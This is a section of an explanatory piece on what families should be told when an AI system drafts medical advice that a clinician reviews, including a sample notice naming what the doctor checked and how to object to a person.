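
### What to tell the family

A family can learn very little from a label such as "reviewed by a clinician", because the clinician may have read the whole record or spent 36 seconds on the draft. The label may also discourage the family from checking the advice themselves. For example, a daughter who thinks a doctor has considered her father's kidneys has less reason to mention them.

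Whatever the law requires, a useful notice would name the person who checked the advice, list what that person looked at and explain how to object. For a drafted reply about the father's knee, it might read:

> An AI system drafted this reply. Dr Lee read it on 6 October and changed the painkiller. She checked your father's list of medicines but did not look at his blood tests or speak to him. If he has an illness that this reply does not mention, or if you disagree with the advice, call the clinic and ask for the duty nurse. Do not give him the new tablets until you have spoken to the nurse.

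The sentence about what Dr Lee did not check is probably the most useful, because it shows the daughter where her own knowledge is still needed. The software could fill in part of the notice from its log of which pages Dr Lee opened. She may not have read every page she opened, so she should confirm the list before sending the message.

The notice to families should depend on the form of review. After an AI consultation, the family should know whether the doctor read the transcript or only the summary, and get a copy so that they can correct it. When software only comments on the clinician's decision, a notice about every alert would be confusing. Penda's patients did not see AI Consult. A general statement that the clinic uses such software would be enough for most visits, as long as a family can ask whether the clinician rejected a serious warning and why.

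A family's objection should reach a person who can change the advice, preferably someone other than the clinician who approved it. Honda and colleagues also want families to know when and how to contact a nurse. The family needs to know how soon to expect an answer and what to do in the meantime, because holding off is safe with a new painkiller but may be dangerous with a heart drug the patient already takes. If the clinic also uses AI to answer its phone line or inbox, the family should be able to bypass it. Otherwise, a daughter who reports that the advice ignored her father's kidney disease may get another AI-drafted reply.
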